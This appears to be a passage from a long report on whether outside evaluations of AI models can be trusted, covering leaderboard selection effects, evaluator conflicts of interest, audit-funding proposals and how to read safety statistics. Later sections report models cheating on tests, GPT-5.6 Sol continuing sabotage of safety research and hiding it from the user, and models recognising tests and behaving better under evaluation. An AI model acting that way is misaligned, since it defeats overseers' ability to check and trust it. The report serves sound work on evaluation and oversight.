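A company can also mislead readers without altering any report, by running many tests and publishing only the best result. The clearest study of this looks at Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard run by the organisation LMArena, rather than at safety testing. Visitors to the site ask a question, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The votes determine each model's score, and companies advertised high scores.

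*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) analysed about two million of these contests, involving 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. It found that some companies could test several private variants of a model and choose which to release publicly, so the other scores never appeared. Meta tested 27 private variants before releasing Llama 4. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes with Meta and had its own models on the leaderboard.

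Choosing the best of many scores inflates the result even if all the variants are equally good. Suppose each score equals the variant's true quality plus a random error, which follows a bell curve with a typical size (standard deviation) of σ. The chance that a single error is below some value *x* is Φ(*x*/σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The chance that all 27 are below *x* is

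Φ(*x*/σ)²⁷.

Under this distribution, a company that picks the top score from 27 equally good variants should expect it to be about 2σ too high. The expected excess is about 1.5σ with 10 variants and about 1.2σ with 5. This happens even if every score is honest and well measured.

Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of one Cohere model to see how large the errors were, and the copies' scores differed by 17 points. That gap would be typical if σ were about 15 points, and the best of 27 identical variants would then score about 30 points too high. A single pair gives only a rough estimate of σ, but four other models ranked between the two copies on the leaderboard, so errors of this size could change a model's rank.

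LMArena replied that the paper contained factual errors, that every provider was welcome to submit more models, and that it published scores only for models that companies released. It also objected to simulations that treated all variants as equally good, arguing that the top variant, like a basketball league's best shooter, isn't at the top just through luck.

That last objection is partly right. Suppose the variants also differ in true quality, by as much as the measurement error. The top scorer of 27 will then score about 2.8σ above the average variant, and about half of that lead will be real and half luck. Trying many variants does help a company find a better model, but the winning score still overstates how much better it is.

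Publishing only the released model's score doesn't remove this error if the score includes votes from before the company made its choice. Counting only votes cast after the choice would remove it, because the luck that helped a variant win doesn't carry over to new votes. LMArena's rule had also failed shortly before the paper came out, when Meta promoted Llama 4 with the score of an experimental version tuned for conversation rather than the version people could download. LMArena updated its policies and said that Meta should have made the difference clearer.

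The same problem can affect safety evaluations. Suppose a company asks five evaluators to look for a dangerous ability that its model has, and each independently has a 50 percent chance of finding it. The chance that at least one finds nothing is 1 − 0.5⁵, or about 97 percent. If the company can choose which report to publish, it will almost always have an accurate one, written by a real outside evaluator, that reports no danger. A reader who saw all five reports would typically learn that two or three evaluators had found the ability.

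A redaction statement would not reveal that another evaluation had gone unpublished, because the published report could itself be complete. A list of everyone the company had asked for an evaluation would reveal it, provided the list came out before the results. The autumn agreements with OpenAI partly serve this purpose. OpenAI named its four assessors and their subjects in November 2026, before most of the work began, and Apollo announced that it would publish two reports. If only one appears, outsiders will know to ask about the other.

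## Does the evaluator depend on the company it evaluates?

An evaluator with full control over its report can still soften it because it needs something that only the company can give, such as money, access to the next model, a job or a friendship. These ties matter because outsiders can't see most of the small judgements in an evaluation, such as whether to run a test again or how strongly to word a doubt, and a dependent evaluator has a reason to favour the company in each one. A tie doesn't prove that any particular finding is wrong.

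### The ties and where to look for them

| Tie | How it could affect a finding | Where an outsider can look |
|---|---|---|
| Fees | A harsh report may cost the evaluator its next contract | Funding pages, charity accounts, the system card |
| Free computing | The evaluator may be unable to afford large tests without it | Acknowledgements and footnotes |
| Equity | Staff who own shares lose money if a finding hurts the company | Conflict-of-interest policies, past employers in staff biographies |
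| Other contracts | The evaluator may want to protect a larger consulting business | Client lists and press releases |
| Future access | An evaluator without an invitation can't test unreleased models | Terms of access, and what happened after earlier critical reports |
| Job moves | Staff may judge former colleagues or hope for a job | Biographies and professional profiles |
| Shared circles | Staff may avoid embarrassing friends, or share their blind spots | Disclosures in reports, shared offices, board memberships |

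These ties can influence an evaluator even if nobody makes a threat. Suppose a client pays an evaluator $1 million a year, and losing that client would mean losing three years of work. If a harsh report raises the chance of that loss from 10 to 30 percent, it costs the evaluator about $600,000 on average. An evaluator that charges nothing can still lose access. Companies let evaluators in voluntarily, so "you have to stay on their good side", as Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, told Axios.

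An evaluator's other contracts with a developer can make it more dependent than the evaluation fee does. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, recall that the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned millions in consulting fees from Enron, the energy company whose books it was auditing, and ignored signs of fraud. They also point out that evaluators may recruit from AI companies, whose staff usually have to wait before selling their shares. A new recruit may therefore still own shares in a former employer.

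Free computing is harder to classify. AI companies charge by the token, a unit of text a few characters long, and large tests use many tokens. Readers discussing *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* noted METR's estimate that its investigation of the Hugging Face attack used about $400,000 worth of tokens at OpenAI's expense. Those tokens are hardly a gift to METR, just as a factory's electricity is hardly a gift to the safety inspector who uses it there. But METR also uses free tokens for its own research and engineering, and would otherwise have to buy them or do without.

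### What the evaluators' policies allow

METR, Apollo Research and Transluce take different positions on funding. METR is funded mainly by donations. It has accepted no funding from AI companies apart from tokens for using their models, and it refuses gifts made or directed by employees of frontier AI companies. Apollo generally asks the companies it works for to pay a fair market price. Transluce's independence policy rules out funding that would give the funder a say over what it publishes.

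Apollo Research charges for evaluations because it wants evaluation to become an established industry, in which evaluators earn a living from their work. *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (Apollo Research, 2025) rules out payment that depends on the result. Outside its evaluation contracts, Apollo also turns down grants and investments from organisations it evaluates or expects to evaluate. These rules stop a company from buying one favourable finding. They do less to keep the wish for another contract from influencing findings, and Apollo's published rules set no limit on the share of its income that can come from one client.

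METR's approach avoids that problem, but it is expensive. Elizabeth Barnes, METR's founder, wrote in a post that METR has to keep up with safety research at the leading companies, and so hires people who might otherwise work there. Donors have been generous so far, and METR's *Updates* lists about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026. That should make METR less vulnerable to any single funder, but few other evaluators could count on that much.

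Apollo bars anyone with a financial interest in a company from taking part in evaluating it. METR's public summary of its longer policy commits it to reducing conflicts of interest where possible and disclosing any that remain in the relevant report, which leaves readers to decide how much they matter. Apollo's published rule covers only financial interests, whereas METR has also disclosed friendships. Transluce's rule on editorial control does not by itself address an employee's shares or friendships.

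An outsider can't easily tell whether an evaluator followed its conflict-of-interest policy in a given case. It would help if each report stated how many people had recused themselves, or that nobody needed to.

### FrontierMath and the late disclosure

The best-known dispute over a benchmark's funding was about a mathematics benchmark, not a safety one. In November 2024 Epoch AI, a nonprofit that studies trends in AI, announced FrontierMath, a set of very hard, unpublished mathematics problems. The best models at the time solved about 2 percent of them. On 20 December OpenAI announced that its new o3 model had scored about 25 percent. Epoch revised its FrontierMath paper the same day to acknowledge OpenAI's support, which it had not mentioned before.

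OpenAI had commissioned the problems and had access to most of the questions and solutions. Some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known this. Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, admitted in January 2025 that Epoch should have been more open. He said the contract had kept Epoch from disclosing the partnership until around o3's launch, and that Epoch should have negotiated harder. OpenAI had agreed only verbally not to train its models on the problems. Epoch also withheld the solutions to about 50 problems so it could run its own check.

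None of this shows that OpenAI cheated. Epoch's lead mathematician thought the score was genuine, but said Epoch couldn't vouch for it until it had tested the model itself. The o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 scored about 10 percent when Epoch tested it. The drop isn't evidence that OpenAI had trained on the answers either, because OpenAI had used more computing power in December, the released model was a different version, and Epoch had updated the set of problems.

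For six weeks, readers wrongly believed that no AI company had paid for FrontierMath or seen its problems. Access to the problems can help a company even if it never trains on them, for example by letting it choose the model version that scores best on them. If they had known of the arrangement, readers could have allowed for this, and the mathematicians could have decided whether they still wanted to take part.

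The case led to much better disclosure, and Epoch now promises to disclose research sponsorship and data-access agreements with industry. But it has kept working for the companies whose models it tests. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists OpenAI's payment for developing FrontierMath and two further OpenAI projects in 2026, one of them an audit of the FrontierMath data. It also lists model evaluations for Google DeepMind and xAI. Epoch gives amounts for the large donations it receives but not for these contracts, so an outsider can see who its clients are but not how much it depends on them. Epoch also invests some of its funds in a diversified portfolio that includes AI and semiconductor shares.

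### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

FrontierMath can't show whether dependence changes what evaluators report, because nobody knows what an independent Epoch would have done differently. Showing that requires an experiment, and the best evidence comes from *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). For that study, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked for two years with the pollution regulator in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India.

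Since 1996, Gujarat had required plants with a high potential for pollution to submit a yearly audit. The plant chose and paid the auditor, who visited three times a year to measure pollutants in its wastewater and chimney gases. Safeguards limited a team to 15 plants a year and a firm to three years in a row at the same plant, and an auditor who filed false reports could lose its certificate. Even so, plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind, would have cost roughly 40,000, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

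Duflo and colleagues put 233 of 473 plants, chosen by lottery, under a new system and left the other 240 under the old one. The new system had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits, called back-checks, to repeat a random 20 percent of the auditor's readings. Half of these visits took place within ten days.
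- In the second year, pay also depended on accuracy. The least accurate quarter of auditors got 35,000 rupees per audit and the most accurate half got 52,500.

Near the end of the second year, the team also back-checked some plants under the old system, without warning the auditors. At those plants, 29 percent of audit readings falsely showed pollution below the legal limit. Under the new system, these false readings were 23 percentage points less common, a fall of about 80 percent. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully when the plant hadn't chosen and paid them, so the improvement didn't come just from replacing bad auditors with good ones.

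Six months after the last audits, average pollution was also lower at the plants in the new system, by 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the usual spread in readings. The dirtiest plants cut their emissions most. They had the strongest reason to, since the regulator kept its harshest penalties for plants far over the limit.

Under the old system, far too many of the auditors' readings fell just below the legal limit. A false reading in that range makes a plant look compliant and probably attracts less attention than a very low one.

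Outsiders could look for the same pattern in AI evaluations, since companies also set thresholds at which they promise stronger precautions. But AI evaluations provide few results, which makes chance harder to rule out. If close results were equally likely to fall above or below a limit, at least 70 of 100 would fall below it about once in 25,000 tries, while at least four of five would do so 19 percent of the time. Anthropic's private estimate that AI had sped up its research by a factor of slightly less than two, its threshold, is therefore not suspicious by itself. A developer may also hold a model back to keep it under a limit. In Gujarat, the back-checks ruled out innocent explanations of this kind by showing that true pollution was typically higher than reported.

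The same audit firms behaved differently under different incentives, which is the finding most relevant to AI. Readers therefore can't rely on an evaluator's good character, or even on its good record with other clients. The low audit prices are another warning, because a company that gives its evaluator too little money or time may get a report on tests that nobody ran properly. Plants also knew the dates of the audit visits, so they could run their pollution controls harder on those days, which is similar to evaluation awareness in AI models.

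Other features of the Gujarat experiment apply less well to AI. The auditors there measured known pollutants with standard equipment, and someone else could repeat a reading within days. AI evaluators often disagree about what to measure, and a second team would need the same model and similar access. The law also required the plants to submit audits, whereas an AI company can usually turn an evaluator away. Duflo and colleagues tested the four changes together, so they can't say how much each contributed, and they warn that the results may not apply to other sectors. The experiment also mostly concerns money, so it gives good reason to worry about an evaluator that companies hire and pay, but much less reason to worry about one like METR, whose ties are mainly social.

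### Can METR check Anthropic?

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give outside evaluators "such as METR" employee-like access to the company. He cited a precedent in banking, where regulators sometimes place supervisors alongside a bank's employees. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) answered that METR was too close to Anthropic, too small and too easy to remove to do anything comparable.

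Gyges considers the social ties the most serious problem and relies mainly on METR's own disclosures as evidence. METR had disclosed that "some METR staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies" and that it works in Constellation, a shared research centre that hosts some AI company staff. Gyges argues that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have to step aside, and that METR might have to withdraw under such rules. Gyges suggests that METR hire an accounting firm to review its conflicts of interest publicly.

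The financial argument concerns Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, a large funder of nonprofit work on AI. According to Gyges, its main funders have invested in Anthropic, and its former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works there and is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. Coefficient funded the organisation from which METR split off in 2023. Gyges writes that METR has mostly cut that tie but recently received $10 million from a Coefficient-funded programme at the RAND Corporation, a research institute. Gyges suspects that the money was always meant for METR but concedes that this can't be proved.

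This chain is a fairly weak sign of dependence. Even if the $71 million METR raised in 2026 includes the RAND money, that money is only about a seventh of the total. An investor's foundation might also want honest warnings about the investor's own company. The funder would have real leverage only if METR couldn't easily replace the money and the funder might withdraw it over a critical report. By that standard, Epoch AI, which lists about $48 million from Coefficient Giving since 2022, has more reason for concern than METR.

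Gyges makes a stronger argument about size. METR has about 35 employees, few of whom test models, while Anthropic has thousands. More money lets METR hire, but Anthropic began by giving six METR employees access to its internal tools. Six people can investigate a few questions well but can't watch a whole company.

Arguably the most important objection Gyges raises is that METR has no power Anthropic can't take back, though Gyges lists it last, as the least important. METR could deal with many social ties by recusing people or hiring outside its usual circle, but Anthropic could still withdraw access from an evaluator with no such ties. Bank supervisors, by contrast, don't need a bank's permission to examine it. Gyges notes that Anthropic could have signed an agreement giving a real auditor enforceable powers.

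In *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR denied that its early pilots had provided "meaningful oversight". It has also publicly criticised Anthropic's risk reports, most recently in November 2026. This counts against Gyges's suggestion that METR's staff would mostly be spending time with friends, but it doesn't rule out a milder influence that might have led METR to drop some criticisms it had considered.

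Gyges also accuses Amodei of lying to sabotage regulation, and METR of complicity for not correcting the comparison. The evidence supports the claim that METR lacks a regulator's independence and power, but we can infer very little from it about anyone's motives.

### The charge of a shared ideology

*Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that some White House officials and AI executives consider the existing evaluators too close to the top AI companies. Critics have also singled out individuals at METR and elsewhere for ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has long treated advanced AI as a possible threat to humanity. Many early AI safety researchers and donors came from the movement.

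Curi gives two examples of personal connections. One of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. In the second example, an Anthropic employee left to work at METR. A METR spokesperson replied that Christiano joined the board after the investigation ended. AI companies and safety officials said that the field has always been small and close-knit, and that people from the leading companies are well suited to judge what models can do.

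The spokesperson's answer matters because an appointment made after the investigation can't have been a board tie during it. The answer would matter less if the appointment had already been under discussion. The small size of the field explains why such ties exist, but it doesn't make them harmless. An evaluator can't avoid them all, which is a reason to disclose them routinely.

Critics who mention both effective altruism and friendship with the companies are describing two different biases. Friends at a company might make an evaluator gentler, while a strong belief that AI could cause a catastrophe might make it harsher, or more willing to treat weak evidence as alarming. These biases don't reliably cancel out, and a reader can't correct for both by discounting every finding. It makes more sense to be wary of reassuring findings if the concern is friendship, and of alarming ones if it is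 ideology.

Shared beliefs can have a larger effect on what evaluators choose to test. A group that worries mainly about AI escaping human control may build excellent tests for that and none for a tutoring program that misleads children. Its published findings could all be fair and still give a lopsided picture of the risks. Kalkar and colleagues propose that lawmakers, not evaluators, decide which risks need independent testing. Until then, outsiders can at least ask whether anyone from a different background has tested the same model.

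Replacing the present evaluators would not remove conflicts of interest. Booz Allen, a defence and technology contractor that evaluates AI for its clients, may have fewer ties to the AI safety movement, but it has to please those clients. Elon Musk has suggested that American and Chinese AI companies review each other's models. Rivals would look hard for faults, but they would also gain from finding them, and few companies would want to show a competitor their unreleased work.

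### The dismissals at OpenAI

Close ties between company staff and evaluators can also help evaluators find problems. A company researcher who trusts an outsider may mention which test looked odd or which document to ask for. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, in a dispute partly about such contacts.

OpenAI said it fired three safety researchers for a "breach of trust" after an investigation found that they had broken its policies on handling sensitive information, the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The company said the dismissals were not about safety concerns or speaking out. Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation. Korbak said that talking to METR was part of the job, but that OpenAI objected to the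 manner of those communications.

In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni deny having leaked a story to the press about new model designs that would be harder to monitor. They write that internal policies for the Hugging Face investigation were still taking shape during the investigation, and that Korbak tried to follow them as they stood. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep models' reasoning readable. The letter says that board members and senior executives knew about this work, and that Balesni removed sensitive details before sharing documents. Wang's case involved access to an executive's email, which OpenAI had granted for recruiting. The letter says OpenAI's IT staff failed to remove the access when Wang asked.

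The two accounts are partly compatible, because an employee can break a real confidentiality rule in good faith while trying to help an outside investigation. To judge whether dismissal was fair, an outsider would need the messages and the rules in force when the three sent them.

Whoever is right, if staff can't tell which contact with METR was acceptable and which was grounds for dismissal, they are safest answering only what an evaluator formally asks. The evaluator might then keep all its logins and scheduled interviews but miss a hint that would have led it to the right question. Its report wouldn't show this, because the evaluator wouldn't know what it had missed. Korbak and colleagues say they fear this chilling effect, and they asked OpenAI to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. Publishing such rules would be the best available sign that staff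 can still speak to evaluators.

The letter also warned that OpenAI might use the dismissals as a pretext to end its work with METR or to restrict evaluators. On 22 October, less than two weeks after the dismissals became public, METR published the results of a three-week test of OpenAI's internal monitoring, according to METR's list of posts. That test must have begun before the dismissals, so it is weak evidence about access afterwards. OpenAI named four outside assessors in November, which is better evidence that it didn't abandon outside assessment.

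Before joining OpenAI, Balesni helped found Apollo Research and Wang led a team at the UK's AI Security Institute. Evaluators who hope for such jobs may go easy on a future employer. But former evaluators inside a company also know what outsiders need to see, and the three researchers had argued for more openness. Job moves can therefore alert a reader to a possible conflict of interest, but they don't show whether the company influenced the evaluator or the evaluator influenced the company.

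### Would a common fund help?

Critics of the present system often propose that companies pay into a common fund and let someone else choose the evaluators. Anthropic has conceded that pooled or government money would be better than paying its own evaluator. Kalkar and colleagues compare the present system to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks paid the agencies that rated their securities. A bank that didn't get the top rating from one agency could go to another, and agencies gave top ratings to securities backed by risky mortgages.

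Koivula and Tlaie suggest that each leading company contribute 0.05 percent of its capital spending on general-purpose AI to a fund for assessments. At 2025 levels, that would have been about $10 million to $50 million per company, similar to what large American companies pay their financial auditors. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, choose and pay the assessors, and rotate them after a set period with one company. Koivula and Tlaie want the Frontier Model Forum, the industry's own body, to provide the first money.

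Kalkar and colleagues prefer a compulsory fund because a voluntary one depends on the goodwill of the companies. They cite Meta's Oversight Board, which hears appeals about content on Meta's platforms. Meta can't take back the $130 million it put into a trust for the board, and separate trustees must agree before a board member loses their contract. Money already in the trust is therefore quite safe, but the board still relies on Meta to add more.

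In their scheme, evaluators would bid for work by submitting testing plans, and a committee whose members serve fixed terms would choose among them, looking first at competence and then at cost. A company could object that an evaluator had a conflict of interest or lacked expertise, but couldn't pick a replacement. The fund would pay when the evaluator completed agreed stages of the work, whatever it found. It would also keep a reserve to repeat tests, and neither the company nor the original evaluator could block a repeat. Kalkar and all three co-authors belong to the Independent AI Evaluation Foundation, so they may have an interest in how such a fund would spend its money.

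A fund like this would deal well with fees, because a company couldn't reward leniency with another contract and an evaluator that took the work seriously wouldn't lose it to a cheaper competitor. The fund would do less about the other ties. A company that could still refuse to admit the evaluator, or give it a slow connection and three days, would keep much of its power. If a neutral body assigns evaluators, companies therefore also need a duty to give them access, which only a law or a binding contract can create. A fund also can't assign a stranger if everyone qualified knows everyone else, though steady money might bring new people into the field.

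The Gujarat trial supports the basic idea, but it doesn't show that pooled money and random assignment would be enough. Duflo and colleagues argue that each part of their system needed the others. A plant could still have paid an auditor on the side if there had been no back-checks, and auditors would still have profited from a reputation for leniency if they hadn't been randomly assigned. The old system already included rotation, one of Koivula and Tlaie's safeguards, yet almost a third of its readings were false.

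Back-checks would also have to be more frequent for AI. When each reading in Gujarat had a 20 percent chance of being rechecked, an auditor who falsified ten had an 89 percent chance of having at least one rechecked. At the same rate, an evaluator that does three evaluations a year would have only a 49 percent chance of having any of them repeated. Matching the 89 percent would mean repeating slightly more than half of all evaluations, each with its own access, staff and computing costs. A fund that paid only for the first round of tests would leave out the back-checks, which caught false readings in Gujarat.

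## Does the evidence in the report support its conclusion?

An evaluator with deep access, enough time and no ties to the developer can still publish a conclusion that its tests don't support. Readers can often spot this from the report alone, by comparing the sentence people quote with the tests behind it.

Identifying what kind of claim the conclusion makes helps a reader judge the evidence for it. OpenAI's playbook for outside evaluations separates claims about the most a model can do, how well safeguards resist attack, and how models compare. To compare models fairly, an evaluator gives them all the same software and budget. That setup may suit none of them, so the scores can show which model is stronger while understating what it could do at its best. Claims about misalignment are even harder to test, and the playbook leaves open how to do it.

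### What evaluators leave out

In *What information should AI evaluators share?*, ISED, Canada's industry department, proposes that every report state, at a minimum, the purpose of the test, the method, the exact model and settings, the limits of the results (including statistical uncertainty) and any conflicts of interest. Evaluators may withhold dangerous questions, attack methods and test items that could leak into a model's training data, but should then describe how they built and checked the material. An evaluator could therefore withhold a set of questions about pathogens for security reasons, but should still say how many questions there were.

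Most published results fall well short of this. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *EVALUATION CARDS*, built a tool that gathers scattered results into one standard record, and applied it to 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and about 102,000 results. In 96.5 percent of cases, at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test was missing, such as the prompt template or the limit on output length. The median benchmark had only 10.7 percent of the documentation that the tool checks for. For 98.2 percent of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a result. When several organisations reported the same measure, their results differed by more than the tool's 5 percent threshold about half the time.

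These figures cover public benchmark results in general, not just safety evaluations before release. The tool also draws on existing databases, so it may miss information published elsewhere. Because almost everyone omits something, an omission is weak evidence of concealment, but a reader can't check a result without the missing settings.

Some evaluators state their limits plainly. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for METR, says at the start that it relied solely on Anthropic's internal report, that it was "relatively lightweight", and that Anthropic could have vetoed it. These disclosures make clear that the review is not a new set of tests.

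### Which model the evaluator tested

Different models can have the same name. In August 2026 OpenAI gave ChatGPT's paying users an updated GPT-5.6 Sol but kept the July version under the same name in ChatGPT Work and its coding tool Codex, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026). Anyone who cites METR's June findings as evidence about the August model is citing tests of a different model.

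SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* helps readers judge whether its results apply to the released model. It attributes some results to a "representative launch candidate" and others to the "railfree" version, and it notes that OpenAI had switched off its biological content filters. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) summarizes this work and gives several benchmark scores for SecureBio's "strongest reported configurations". Readers can't tell from that wording which scores came from a model like the released one.

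### How much testing, and how hard the evaluator tried

An evaluation can include many tests but have few where they matter most. METR's software suite has 228 tasks, but only five would take a person 16 hours or longer, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*. An estimate far above 16 hours depends heavily on those five. The security company Irregular ran GPT-5.6 Sol on 197 hacking challenges, but only nine were in the hardest category.

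Percentages can also obscure how few cases they are based on. The AI Security Institute put GPT-5.6 Sol into situations where sabotage of safety research had already begun, and the model actively continued it about 1 percent of the time. In 76 percent of those cases, it hid this from the user. OpenAI's card doesn't give the number of cases, so 76 percent could mean 13 of 17 or 130 of 171.

The effort put into a test can change a score as much as the choice of model does. When the institute raised the token budget for one set of simulated network attacks from 10 million to 100 million, performance improved by up to 59 percent and was still rising, according to OpenAI's playbook. An evaluator who stopped at 10 million would have published an accurate score that understated what the model could do. Good reports give the tools, the number of attempts and the budget, and state whether more effort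 was still improving results, in which case the score is a minimum.

Readers should also check whether any runs are missing from the score. OpenAI disclosed that it ran only 34 of the 40 challenges in one hacking benchmark because of infrastructure problems. Readers can calculate how much such a gap could matter. If a model solved 17 of the 34, it scored 50 percent, but its score on all 40 could have been anywhere from 42.5 percent (if it failed the other six) to 57.5 percent (if it solved them).

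How refusals are scored can matter more. On a test of practical laboratory knowledge, GPT-5.4 scored 65 percent when OpenAI counted refusals as wrong answers and 83.8 percent when it counted them as right. The expert baseline was 80 percent, so whether the model appeared to beat the experts depended on the scoring rule.

Automatic scores may also credit a model for cheating. METR first estimated GPT-5.4's time horizon at about 13 hours. The estimate fell to about 6 hours after people reviewed the successes and disqualified those that exploited flaws in the tests. Software can do some of this review, but its work needs checking too. UK AISI compared its cheating monitor with examples that staff had found by hand, and called the resulting cheating rates lower bounds because the monitor could still miss cases. If a report mentions only "automated review", readers can't tell how many cases the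 software missed.

### What the score is compared with

GPT-5.6 Sol got 55.5 percent on SecureBio's virology questions, while the 36 human virologists SecureBio tested averaged 22.1 percent. Without the human scores, a reader could take 55.5 percent for a mediocre result. The comparison makes it worrying, although answering written questions isn't the same as working in a laboratory. For another biology test, OpenAI set its benchmark at the 80th percentile of 12 experts' scores. With so few experts, that percentile depends on two or three scores.

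Comparisons with earlier models are easier to make and to misread. Apollo Research found no evidence that GPT-5.6 Sol posed "substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming" than the models it was compared with. This relative finding is reassuring only if the earlier models were safe. If each of five releases were 15 percent riskier than the one before, an evaluator might truthfully report no substantial increase each time, even though the risk doubled over the five releases.

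To compare models fairly, the evaluator also has to examine each one equally closely. The AI Security Institute could read GPT-5.6 Sol's full reasoning but not that of the older models, so it could notice bad intentions in the new model that it would have missed in the old ones. OpenAI's system card includes a warning about this.

Small differences in scores may be due to luck. ISED describes a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly. The 95 percent confidence interval, which indicates how far the score might shift with a different set of similar questions, runs from 74 to 89 percent. If another model scores 87, that is little reason to think it is better.

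In the institute's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol completed a simulated attack on a company network in 7 of 10 attempts, against 2 of 10 for GPT-5.5. By a standard test for small samples, two equally good models would show a gap at least that large about 7 percent of the time. On a second simulation, GPT-5.6 Sol reached a late stage in 3 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 1 of 10, a gap that chance would produce more than half the time. The first result is decent evidence of improvement, especially since GPT-5.6 Sol also did better on other tests, but the second adds very little.

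Finally, a score needs a threshold for concern, and the evaluator or developer should have set it before seeing the results. In one of OpenAI's biology tests, a model predicts how well variants of a virus's shell will package genetic material. OpenAI "preliminarily" used 0.600 as its threshold, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.529. OpenAI based the threshold on expert advice but doesn't say in the system card when it chose the number. Nothing suggests that OpenAI changed the threshold to suit the model. A reader can check by looking for the same test and threshold in an earlier system card, or in a safety policy that predates the model.

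### What a clean result can rule out

Many safety evaluations report that something didn't happen. How much this proves depends on the number of trials.

Suppose a model misbehaves in a fraction *p* of uses, and an evaluator runs *n* independent trials. The chance of seeing no misbehaviour at all is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result, set that chance to 5 percent:

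(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

For small *p*, the natural logarithm of 1 − *p* is close to −*p*. Taking logarithms of both sides therefore gives *np* ≈ 3, or

*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

The rule of three approximates the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate. It slightly overstates the bound when *n* is small, so the table below uses the exact formula.

| Clean trials | Upper bound on failure rate | Failures in a million uses at that rate |
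|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 260,000 |
| 50 | 6% | 60,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |

The bound is an upper limit on the failure rate, not an estimate of it. After 300 trials without a failure, the true rate could be zero, or it could be 10,000 failures in a million uses. That uncertainty may be acceptable for a minor fault, but it is clearly too great for an action that could do serious damage even once.

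The same arithmetic applies to tests of ability. GPT-5.6 Sol solved none of Irregular's nine hardest challenges, which OpenAI reports as 0 percent. With nine trials, the upper bound is 28 percent, so the result is compatible with a model that could solve more than a quarter of such challenges.

Even these bounds are too optimistic if the trials resemble one another. Suppose an evaluator writes 10 scenarios and runs each 30 times. If the model always does the same thing in a given scenario, the 300 runs contain only 10 independent pieces of evidence, and the bound is 26 percent instead of 1 percent. Usually the truth lies somewhere in between. A common approximation for the effective number of trials is

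*n* / [1 + (*m* − 1)*r*],

where *m* is the number of runs per scenario and *r* is the correlation between runs of the same scenario. With *r* at just 0.2, the 300 runs are worth about 44 independent ones, and the bound is about 7 percent. A report should therefore give the number of scenarios as well as the number of runs.

Missed failures also raise the upper bound on the failure rate. If a monitor catches only half of all misbehaviour, 300 trials with no detected misbehaviour are consistent with a rate of about 2 percent.

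Unrepresentative trials are a bigger problem, because extra runs can't make up for them. A model might behave well for an hour but start ignoring instructions after eight hours. An evaluator who ran only one-hour tasks could collect a million clean trials and learn nothing about this. The bound applies only to situations like those in the test, so readers have to judge from the task descriptions how much real use resembles them.

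### When the model recognises the test

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, can make every trial unrepresentative in the same way. Suppose a test would catch a badly behaved model 90 percent of the time if the model didn't recognise the test. If the model recognises 80 percent of tests and behaves well in all of those, the chance of catching it falls to 18 percent. A clean result would then be barely reassuring. Apollo declined to assess Claude Opus 4.6 for essentially this reason.

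Recent measurements vary widely. The Anthropic figures below come from its system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, as quoted in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026). The others come from OpenAI's system card and playbook.

| Model | Who measured it | What counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (checkpoint) | Apollo | The model voiced awareness of an alignment test | 43% of samples |
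| GPT-5.5 | Apollo | Moderate or stronger signs of awareness, in tests that gave the model a reason to score badly | 52% of samples |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Apollo | The model voiced awareness of an alignment test | 16% of samples |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | AI Security Institute | Signs of awareness in two sabotage tests | 3.2% and 9% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | Readings from inside the model linked awareness to a choice it made | 36% of transcripts |
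| Claude Mythos 5.2 | Anthropic | The same | 43% of transcripts |

These rates can't be ranked against each other because each evaluator used its own tests and definitions. Anthropic's measure is the strictest in one respect, since it counts awareness only when the awareness seems to have affected the model's behavior. It can also detect awareness that the model never puts into words.

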